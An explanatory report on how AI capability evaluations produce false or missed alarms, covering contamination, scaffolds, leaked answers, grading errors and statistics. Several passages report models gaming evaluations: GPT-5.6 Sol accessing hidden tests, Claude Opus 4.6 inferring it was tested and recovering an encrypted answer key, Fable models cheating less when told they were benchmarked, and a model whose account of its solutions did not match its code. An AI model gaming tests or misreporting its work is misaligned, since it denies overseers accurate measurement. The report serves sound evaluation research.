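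Contamination weakens an alarm more when the alarm is about finding new attacks. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, OpenAI worried about contamination and built a replacement test from newer flaws before relying on the result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different known flaw, and used that one to run its own code.

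The attack worked, so Astra's memory was useful outside a question-and-answer test. But this result supports an alarm only about old, unfixed flaws, not about new attacks at OpenAI's Critical level. Knowing many old attacks probably helps a model find new ones, as it helps human researchers, but testers can only find out by giving the model software whose flaws nobody has published.

The same distinction can apply within a single biology result. A high score on a contaminated test might justify an alarm at Anthropic's first threshold, if the model can explain and apply what it remembers, but be no evidence about the second threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon.

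## Tool access: when the score comes from the setup

Even when a model has no memory of a test, much of its score can come from the tools it is given. Suppose the model in the forty hacking exercises has a command line, a web search and a debugger, which is a program for stepping through other software as it runs. The debugger may extend the model's real ability by helping it find a flaw that it would have missed by reading the code. With the web search, the model may find a write-up of the exercise and copy the flag, so that the tool supplies the answer. If the command line can reach the script that checks the flags, the model may find a way to pass the check without doing the task.

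These effects depend on how a model uses a tool, and one tool can produce all of them. A web search can turn up the manual for old software, which human attackers also read, or the solution to the task. Testers therefore learn very little from a list of the tools a model had, and have to read the record of what it did with them.

### Why tool-assisted scores usually count

Someone who uses a model to break into a company will give it a command line, a debugger and an internet connection, so a test without these tools doesn't measure the danger companies actually face. The harm to the victim is the same whether the skill was in the model's weights or in the software around them. OpenAI follows the same reasoning in its policy of asking testers to use the best scaffolds available.

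ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a scaffold can affect a score, although the test doesn't cover anything dangerous. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that the model's best score was 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's own software for managing a long conversation.

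Neither setup contains any answers. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its reasoning from earlier requests, and the software condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its previous work. A person who could remember only what they had written on a notepad between moves would probably struggle with these games too.

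The setup mattered more than reasoning effort. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of effort, and its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also scored higher on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (100%) than on the standard one (70.3%), according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

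A company with a capability threshold needs to know what someone could do with this particular model, and the adapted score is the better guide to that. With an alert threshold of 80%, the choice of setup alone would have decided whether either Astra model triggered an alert. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard setup, because a minimal interface shared by every developer's models allows a fair comparison. Some people took the gap as a reason to distrust the higher score. The Next Web's headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (a harness is a scaffold) goes too far, because software that contained nothing about the games could not have solved them by itself.

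The argument is weaker for scaffolds that people write with the test in mind. Engineers who have studied the forty exercises could build in a list of the flaws to look for, and the score would partly reflect the engineers' work. An attacker could write such a list too, but only after learning the same things about a real target. This weakness doesn't apply when the model builds its own tools. In another of ARC Prize's setups, Astra could run code, and it wrote a maze solver, planners and small libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such help. That caution is fair when comparing Astra with people, but it is no reason to discount an alarm, because an attacker's copy of the model could write the same programs.

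### What a real attacker would lack

Real attackers have tools too, so a tool's effect on the score is spurious only if it depends on something they would lack. One example is an answer key, since companies don't publish instructions for breaking into their current systems. Another is a grading script. A model can pass a test by fooling the script, but that wouldn't get an attacker a company's customer records.

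Looking up a leaked answer makes a model's score spurious only if the model could not have worked out the answer itself. Testers can only find out whether it could by removing the leaked answer and running the task again.

Testers also need to apply the rule with a particular attacker in mind. Each of ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. A state intelligence service could easily spend that much, but a novice probably couldn't. A result that depends on a very large budget may therefore be sound evidence for a threshold about well-funded teams but poor evidence for one about actors with few resources. Similarly, an outsider may be unable to get software that only the developer has. But testers should be slow to rely on this, because someone else may publish an equivalent while the model is still in use.

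Some thresholds involve no outside attacker. If the concern is that the model itself will sabotage an institution or take over AI research, the relevant access is what it would have inside the company. Private code, internal search tools and a large allowance of computing power are therefore realistic, even if no criminal could obtain them.

### Leaked answers on BrowseComp

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 problems that a model solves by searching the web, it had to distinguish answers the model found through real searching from leaked ones. Anthropic could not reasonably remove the search tool, because the test measures how well a model uses it.

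Anthropic found 11 problems on which the model's answer had come from the benchmark's own materials. In nine of them, the model came across answers that were already public, according to Samsen Knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, a summary of Anthropic's account. PKM Wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* describes this as ordinary leakage through sources such as papers and blog posts. In the other two, the model suspected it was taking a test, worked out which one, and recovered the protected answer key. It used 40.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) on one of these problems. The Decoder reported that the model obtained the answers to all 1,266 problems this way.

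Those 11 cases, 0.87% of the problems, came from a setup in which several copies of the model worked together. Samsen Knowledge gives a rate of 0.24% for a single copy and attributes the difference to the group using more tokens, which gave it more chances to run into leaked material. The extra copies and longer searches that strengthen elicitation therefore also make this kind of artefact more common.

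Anthropic then blocked the leaks and ran the 11 problems again. The model still got eight right, according to the revised system card, the document Anthropic publishes about a model's abilities and risks. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9% and counted as failures eight problems that the model could solve without the leaks.

Anthropic did skip the rerun for the single-copy score. When an improved detection system flagged three more unintended solutions, Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The true figure may be slightly higher, since a rerun might have produced valid solutions. Skipping the rerun hardly matters on a test this large, but in a set of forty exercises each leaked answer changes the score by 2.5 percentage points.

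The rerun corrects the score only for web searching. Getting at the protected answers took some skill, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in, and that skill might matter for another threshold.

### How METR scores runs that involve cheating

Reruns are practical when only 11 problems need them. METR faced a harder case with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested on its usual scaffold. METR found that in some runs the model accessed hidden tests, or hidden material that revealed the expected answer.

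METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation looks for such runs. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, and fix anything that makes it fail for irrelevant reasons. They then run it six times on each task in a separate, larger set, for about 1,000 runs in all. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers check the flagged runs and decide how to score them. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

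METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which is how GPT-5.6 Sol got a time horizon of 11.3 hours and not one of more than 270. The gap is so wide partly because of how METR calculates the horizon. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a task takes a human expert. One way to write such a curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

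Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. The fitted curve puts its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at about 8.5 hours. If reviewers count some cheating runs as successes and the 16-hour success rate rises to 60%, the horizon rises to about 50 hours. At 70%, it exceeds 1,200 hours. In both cases the model succeeds on more than half of the longest tasks available, so the curve reaches 50% at a task length for which there is no data. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

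None of the available rules for scoring cheating runs is neutral. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, though it often could have, as in the BrowseComp rerun. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Dropping them can bias the result because models don't cheat at random. Without the cheating runs, METR had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Its estimate was then 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, compared with 5 to 40 hours under the standard rule.

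METR's definition of cheating includes any strategy that the task rules out, so it also differs from the test of whether a run used something an attacker would lack. A forbidden strategy may still work in a real attack, where the task's rules don't apply, so counting every such run as a failure could hide a dangerous skill. For a capability alarm, reviewers would do better to fail the cheating runs that relied on the grader or the answers and re-examine those that only ignored a restriction.

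The scoring rule can also change how a model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would have put it far ahead of Opus 4.6. The rule mattered less for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. According to gentic.news, METR's figure for that model was about 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and 13 hours when it counted as success.

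METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Longer tasks should reduce the need to extrapolate, but most of the human completion times in the new set are estimated rather than measured.

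### Rerunning the test with tools removed

Testers can find out which part of a setup produced a score by changing one part at a time and rerunning the test. ARC Prize tested Astra with two setups, but the adapted one both kept the model's reasoning and condensed its conversations, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

In the earlier example, a model solved 28 of 40 hacking exercises, above the alert threshold of 20. Its testers suspect that it found some solutions online and tampered with the flag checker on others. They could rerun the exercises as follows.

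| Setup (invented results) | Exercises solved, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Original setup | 28 |
| Web search kept, but pages about the exercises blocked | 24 |
| Flag checker moved to a separate machine | 26 |
| Both of these changes | 21 |
| Original setup without the debugger | 17 |
| No tools at all | 5 |

The model passes four fewer exercises when testers block the solutions and two fewer when they move the checker. It passes seven fewer when they do both, one more than the sum, because it could pass one exercise using either the solutions or the checker. Testing each change separately would have missed that exercise, so testers should also run the setup with every suspected artefact removed at once.

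That combined score of 21 is the one to compare with the alert threshold, and it narrowly supports the alarm. Removing the debugger lowers the score by 11 exercises, more than any of the suspected artefacts would, but this doesn't weaken the alarm because any attacker can get a debugger.

The changes that helped most here let the model keep its tools. The testers kept web search and removed only the pages that gave away the answers, as Anthropic did with BrowseComp. They also kept the command line but moved the checker to where the model couldn't reach it. Cutting off the internet and the command line altogether would have stopped the cheating but also much of the legitimate work, and nobody could have told from the score how much of each it had stopped.

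Everything else has to stay the same between runs, including the wording of the instructions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of a test designed to tempt models into cheating, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work. But if testers removed a tool and reworded the prompt at the same time, they could easily mistake a change of that size for an effect of the tool.

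In the same experiments, peralice at first thought that the automatic grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's description of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look at the code showed that the solutions did not match the description. Reviewers deciding whether a tool supplied an answer should check what the model did and not rely on its own account.

Each setup also needs several runs, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time on tasks near the limit of its ability, even when nothing has changed. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A difference of two exercises between single runs could come from this variation alone.

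The score of five with no tools, in the last row of the table, shows only that this model needs tools to hack, as most human hackers do. This row is the most tempting one to misuse, because a company under pressure to release the model might take it as proof that the setup accounted for nearly all of the score with tools, and call off its safety response.

A bare setup can make a model look much less capable than it is. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores because the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. On one of the games, no frontier model had got past the first level with the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense its conversations. If the games had been a test of hacking, the original score would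 have been a false negative, and the only clue to the error would have been the model's performance on other tasks.

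## Test error: faulty grading, small samples and repeated testing

A model can get the wrong score even if it has never seen the test and finds no answers through its tools. The answer key may contain mistakes, or the grader may accept bad work or reject good work. Even with perfect grading, a model can score well by luck on a test of twenty questions, and a company that runs enough tests will eventually see a lucky result.

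### Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, cites a 2021 estimate that, on average, at least 3.3% of the answers in ten standard test sets were wrong. Such mistakes tend to last. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, point out that test builders rarely recheck answers after release, and that they copy old answers into new tests, mistakes included. To find wrong answers, they compare the results of 114 models. Stronger models should do better on a sound question, so if they do worse, the listed answer is suspect. Of the 200 answers this method ranked as most suspicious, 95% were wrong.

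Hard tests can have far more wrong answer keys. If builders keep only the questions that models fail, they will keep many questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers those correctly is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a difficult image-recognition test, have wrong labels. Anyone who keeps a hacking test difficult by dropping the exercises that models solve runs the same risk.

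An answer key is not enough to grade tests of agents, because the grader has to judge a piece of software or the state of a computer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues wrote a checklist for such tests and applied it to ten popular ones in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). They found seven in which a passing grade did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. They also counted seven in which an agent could complete the task without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it.

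Some of the resulting errors were very large. One test of customer service for an airline included impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counted doing nothing as the right response. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore scored 38%, ahead of one built on GPT-4o. On KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write correct low-level code, weak checks inflated scores by 31 percentage points. When Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a hacking test, they removed a 33-point overestimate, an error large enough to cause a false alarm.

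A larger audit followed in May 2026, when Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. These rates are rough. In three benchmarks with lists of known faults, only 41% to 58% of the agent's findings clearly matched the lists, though some of the others were probably real because at least one list was incomplete. The agent also missed between a sixth and two fifths of the known faults.

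Grading faults can raise or lower a score. A wrong numerical answer in the key almost always lowers it, since a model would have to make the same mistake to benefit. Software tests that are too strict also lower the score, while tests that are too lax raise it. OpenAI found both problems in SWE-Bench Pro. Its engineers named tests that let incomplete work pass as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, more than twice the share its AI reviewers found.

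After an alarm, staff may be tempted to recheck only the answers that passed. This can lower a score but never raise it, so it tends to make real alarms look spurious. Suppose a model solved 28 of 40 hacking exercises, and staff recheck those 28 and find that four solutions don't work, which lowers the score to 24. If they also recheck the 12 failures and find three good solutions that the grader rejected, the correct score is 27.

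### Correct answers marked wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. The agents had to give numerical answers so that the researchers could compare them with the experts' own. At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several wrong. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found and corrected subtle errors. Astra had been right in each of those cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

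Without that second look, the experts' mistakes would have counted as the model's. Errors in the answer key also limit the highest score a model can earn by answering correctly. If five of the 50 official answers had been wrong, a model that made no mistakes would have scored 90% and missed an alert threshold of 95%. These errors matter more as models approach the level of the people who write the tests, because a larger share of the remaining disagreements between model and key will be the experts' mistakes.

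Older physics tests had greatly understated what a model could do. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to review six of these tests. In three tests built from public exercises, the physicists examined 152 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol and blamed the model for only four. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, an equal quantity. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review.

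The size of that rise is less certain than its direction. For four of the six tests, including this one, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so they had little chance of finding bad work that the grader had accepted. They also removed faulty questions, which cut the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam from 202 questions to 116. Removing questions that a model has failed raises its score even if its answers to them were wrong.

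CritPt, a test of frontier physics, gives cleaner evidence about grading. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues kept the wording of 56 of those problems, worked out their own reference answers and graded the model again. It scored 82.6%. The choice of 56 problems may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. If the problems had concerned weapons, a company relying on the published score could have missed a dangerous ability.

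### What 14 out of 20 can show

Suppose the grading is perfect, the alert threshold is 60%, and a model solves 14 of 20 exercises, or 70%. The company wants to know the model's true success rate, which is the share it would solve of all the exercises the testers could have written. The 20 exercises are only a sample, and the model might have solved 11 (55%) or 16 (80%) of a different 20.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method that would capture the true rate about 95% of the time if testers kept drawing new samples. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small tests. With p as the share solved, n as the number of exercises and z = 1.96, it runs from the centre minus the half-width to the centre plus the half-width:

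centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 14 exercises solved out of 20, the centre is 0.668 and the half-width is 0.187, so the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. This range includes true rates well below and far above the alert threshold. A model with a true rate of exactly 60% would solve 14 or more exercises a quarter of the time.

| Result | Share solved | 95% Wilson interval |
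|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48.1% to 85.5% |
| 28 of 40 | 70% | 54.6% to 81.9% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60.4% to 78.1% |
| 280 of 400 | 70% | 65.3% to 74.3% |

A test needs about 100 exercises before the confidence interval around a score of 70% lies entirely above the 60% threshold. Quadrupling the number of exercises only halves the interval's width, so greater precision takes a lot of expert time when each exercise takes days to build. The same arithmetic applies to a staff survey with twenty respondents.

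A score just below the threshold is no more conclusive. Solving 10 of 20 gives an interval of about 30% to 70%, and even a model that solves none could have a true success rate of 16%. A company could decide in advance which end of the interval to compare with its threshold. Using the lower end would prevent most false positives, while using the upper end would prevent most false negatives. A score of 14 out of 20 would raise an alarm only if the company used the upper end.

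The model originally solved 28 of the 40 hacking exercises, well above the alert threshold of 20 (50%). After the testers blocked the leaked solutions and protected the flag checker, it solved 21. The 95% confidence interval for 21 out of 40 is about 37% to 67%, so that result supports the alarm only weakly.

Many evaluators use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), based on the central limit theorem, a result about averages of large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, tested it on simulated data with known true rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model solves all 20 exercises, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the true rate were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend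 the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which uses the results to update an initial assumption about which rates are plausible.

None of these intervals accounts for bad grading. A faulty answer key shifts the whole interval without widening it, so a large test can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

### Questions that stand or fall together

These formulas also assume that questions are independent, but often they aren't. In *TheoPhysEval*, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 unexpectedly solved fewer problems with web search (21) than without it (26). Chandra and colleagues traced most of the difference to a set of linked problems, where a single early sign error in the run with web search carried through and led GLM to miss several of them.

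*GYROval* (2026) gives a standard correction for such groups, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + r × (m − 1)

where m is the average number of questions in a group and r is how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for always. Suppose the forty hacking exercises use eight pieces of software, five exercises each, and r is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the forty exercises carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. Eight groups may also be too few for the usual corrected formulas to work well. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the correction still gave unreliable intervals in small tests.

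Repeated attempts at the same exercise also form a group. Ten attempts at each of forty exercises give 400 results, but testers who treat those as 400 separate exercises will report an interval that is far too narrow. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, warns that the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty, can more than triple once evaluators account for repeats. It also notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

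Repeating a test is still worthwhile because it averages out luck on the exercises in it, but it can't show whether the testers happened to pick exercises that suit the model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency that published the paper, notes in its summary, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A capability alarm is about generalized accuracy, since a real attacker won't choose targets from the test.

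### Running twenty tests

Suppose a company runs 20 independent tests on a model that is safe in every respect, and each test has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. The chance that none does is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%, even though each test looks reliable by itself.

Real tests are rarely independent. They may share a scaffold, a grader or a type of exercise, and they all measure the same model. Suppose each of 20 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If all 20 always gave the same result, the chance of at least one false alarm would also be 5%. If they fell into five independent groups of four, with matching results within each group, it would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Tests whose results tend to match are therefore less likely to produce any false alarm, but when one does, others are likely to as well. Four alarms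 from tests with the same faulty grader are hardly better evidence than one.

Gekker and colleagues recommend some overlap between tests, so that evaluators can use one test to check whether a model was merely lucky or unlucky on another. This works best if the tests cover the same ability with different exercises and different graders.

The simplest way to reduce false alarms from repeated testing is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% across 20 tests, each test can have at most a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. The correction works whether or not the tests are independent, but it makes real dangers easier to miss.

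Suppose a company runs 20 tests of 20 exercises each, and a safe model solves 40% of exercises on average while a dangerous one solves 70%. If each test flags a model that solves at least 12 exercises, it flags a safe model about 6% of the time and misses a dangerous one about 11% of the time. To satisfy the correction, the company has to raise the threshold to 15. Each test then flags a safe model less than 0.2% of the time, but misses a dangerous one 58% of the time.

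A second test avoids much of this drawback. The company can leave the line at 12 and repeat only the tests that trip, using 20 new exercises for each. A safe model trips both versions about 0.3% of the time, and a dangerous one fails to trip at least one about 21% of the time. The gain depends on the second test having independent errors, so reusing a faulty grader would defeat the purpose.

### Picking the best result

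Good elicitation involves trying many prompts and scaffolds, and companies may also test several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Reporting only the best score exaggerates what the model can do. Suppose testers try ten equally good prompts, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each of forty exercises with any of them. The average score will be 20, but the best of the ten will usually be about 25. Testers might conclude that the top-scoring prompt is much better than the others, when its higher score was due to luck.

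The highest-scoring prompt may really be better than the others, and an attacker would look for it too, so averaging over all ten would be wrong when some are poor. Evaluators usually solve this by choosing the prompt on one set of exercises and reporting its score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation (*Best Practice*, 2026). As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the exercises for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score.

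With forty exercises, that leaves only 8 to 12 for the final score. If the model solves 7 of 10, the confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. Unless testers can write more exercises, they therefore have to choose between a biased score and a very uncertain one. Rerunning the chosen prompt on the old exercises helps a little because it removes the luck of a single run, but it doesn't remove any advantage the prompt gained from being tuned to those exercises.

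Scores tend to be higher when an exercise counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 78.7% of attempts at the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but got 91.4% of the questions right at least once in four attempts. An attacker can often keep trying until an exploit works, so success in any of several attempts may be the relevant measure for hacking.

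A success in one of several attempts means much less when the user can't tell which attempt was right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random will be right at least once in ten attempts about 94% of the time. A novice with ten conflicting sets of instructions for a laboratory procedure would have no easy way to pick the correct one. Testers should also set the alert threshold for the number of attempts they plan to allow, because a threshold chosen for single attempts will trigger an alert too early when the model gets ten.

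### Whether developers follow the guidance

Official guidance now covers most of these problems. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidelines and described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The International Network gave more detailed guidance in July, telling evaluators to report error bars, run several trials per question, and work out in advance how many questions they need to detect a difference that matters. It also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators decide on their experiments and draft the form of their report before they start working with the model. A company that fixes its threshold and number of attempts this way can't adjust them after seeing an unwelcome result.

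Many alarms arise from tests that this guidance doesn't cover. The network's document applies to automatically graded question sets and excludes tests of agents, such as long hacking exercises, though it notes that many of the same practices are useful for those tests. Each hacking exercise may cost too much to repeat ten times, and there may be too few exercises for any formula to give a narrow interval.

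Developers did not report uncertainty consistently before the guidance appeared. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three system cards from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed at the time. All three developers used versions of the same virology test, but only Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals for it. None of the cards stated concretely what result would have disproved its conclusions about the model's capabilities.

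No similar review seems to exist for the cards published in 2026, so it is hard to say whether practice has improved. Developers do at least revise their results in public. OpenAI (2026) amended its GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September to include results on updated versions of some alignment tests. When Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores of Claude Opus 4.6, it rechecked only the best-scoring of the setups that used a single copy of the model. That was a sensible place to start, because the highest score is the most likely to be inflated, but correcting it alone makes the other setups look slightly better by comparison.

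A card can report uncertainty briefly. For the forty hacking exercises, it could report that the model solved 28 (70%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 82%) in one run, using a scaffold that testers had chosen from ten by comparing them on a separate set of exercises.

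## What false alarms and missed alarms cost

A company still has to decide how to respond to an alarm, even if it has carefully reported its margin of error. It may not learn for weeks whether the model has the dangerous ability, and carrying on as usual until then amounts to ignoring the alarm. The right choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be true, and on how bad it would be to act on a false alarm or ignore a true one.

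### How likely an alarm has to be

Suppose the company can respond by delaying the model's release while it adds safeguards. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true. If the company responds to a false alarm, it loses F through the needless delay. If it ignores a true alarm, it loses M, the harm that a response would have prevented minus the losses from responding.

On average, then, responding wastes (1 − p) × F, and ignoring the alarm costs p × M. Responding is better when

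p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If M is fifty times F, the line is 1/51, or about 2%. The company should then respond even if it is 97% sure that the alarm is false.

M is an average over all missed alarms, most of which would probably not lead to disaster. To use invented figures, if one missed alarm in a hundred caused $300 billion in damage and the rest caused none, the average harm would be $3 billion, fifty times the cost of a needless $60 million delay. M is smaller if the response would prevent only part of the harm, for instance because attackers could soon get an equally capable model elsewhere.

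### What a positive test adds

To use the rule, the company needs a value for p, which it can't get from the test's accuracy alone. Suppose 5% of models at this stage of development have the dangerous ability, and the test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe models. So 45 of the 140 alarms are true, and an alarm raises the probability of danger from 5% to about 32%.

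So two in three alarms would be false, even with a fairly good test. The company should still respond to every alarm if its threshold for responding is 2%.

The company should also have taken precautions before running the test, since the starting probability of 5% is already above the threshold. With these inputs, a clean result changes the decision more than an alarm does, because it lowers the probability to about 0.6% and the company can relax its precautions. This reasoning fits OpenAI's proposal that developers justify a training run before continuing it.

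All of these inputs are open to dispute. Very few models are known to have crossed a capability threshold, so the 5% and the test's error rates are judgements. Contamination, leaked answers and lax grading make a safe model more likely to test positive.

| Inputs | Probability of danger after an alarm | Probability after a clean result | Responding to the alarm pays if M is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
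| 5% of models dangerous, 90% of those caught, 10% of safe models trip | 32% | 0.6% | 2.1 × F |
| Only 1% of models dangerous | 8% | 0.1% | 11 × F |
| Only 0.1% of models dangerous | 0.9% | 0.01% | 111 × F |
| 30% of safe models trip | 14% | 0.7% | 6.3 × F |
| Only 50% of dangerous models caught | 21% | 2.8% | 3.8 × F |

With the original inputs, people who disagree about whether M is ten times F or a thousand times F should agree to respond, because responding is justified whenever M is more than 2.1 times F. The disagreement matters if the ability is very rare. If one model in a thousand is dangerous, the probability that a model is dangerous after an alarm is 0.9%, below the 2% threshold.

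A test that misses half of all dangerous models still gives a useful alarm, but a clean result leaves a 2.8% probability that the model is dangerous, which is too high to be reassuring. Running many tests, by contrast, makes an alarm less informative. In the earlier example of twenty independent tests, a safe model had a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Even if the twenty together caught every dangerous model, a single alarm would raise the probability only from 5% to about 8%.

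### When stopping is itself a risk

So far F has covered only time and money, but some people think a pause can itself be dangerous. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), illustrates this view with numbers. If a developer thinks things have an 80% chance of going well in its own hands but only 60% in anyone else's, then by its own estimate stopping unilaterally makes a good outcome less likely.

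Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. They think getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. In their view, a pause can reduce the danger from rivals as well as from the company's own model.

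That dispute is about a general halt, but it also affects how much harm responding to one alarm could do. Suppose ignoring a true alarm would add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and any pause would add a tenth of a point by letting a less careful rival move ahead. F is 0.1, and M is 0.9 because pausing would add that tenth of a point even if the alarm were true. The line for pausing rises from 2% to 10%. An alarm with a 32% chance of being true still justifies a pause, but the 8% alarm in the second row of the table no longer does. If Lifland is right that pausing improves the chances of a deal, F could be close to zero.

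### What the pauses of 2026 cost

There is little past experience from which to estimate F. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026, Axios noted that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest runs were on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how much money was involved.

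OpenAI estimates that the overhead of monitoring is roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their outputs. The overhead is a smaller share of the company's total computing. If monitored work made up half of a company's computing, for example, the overhead would be about 10% of the total.

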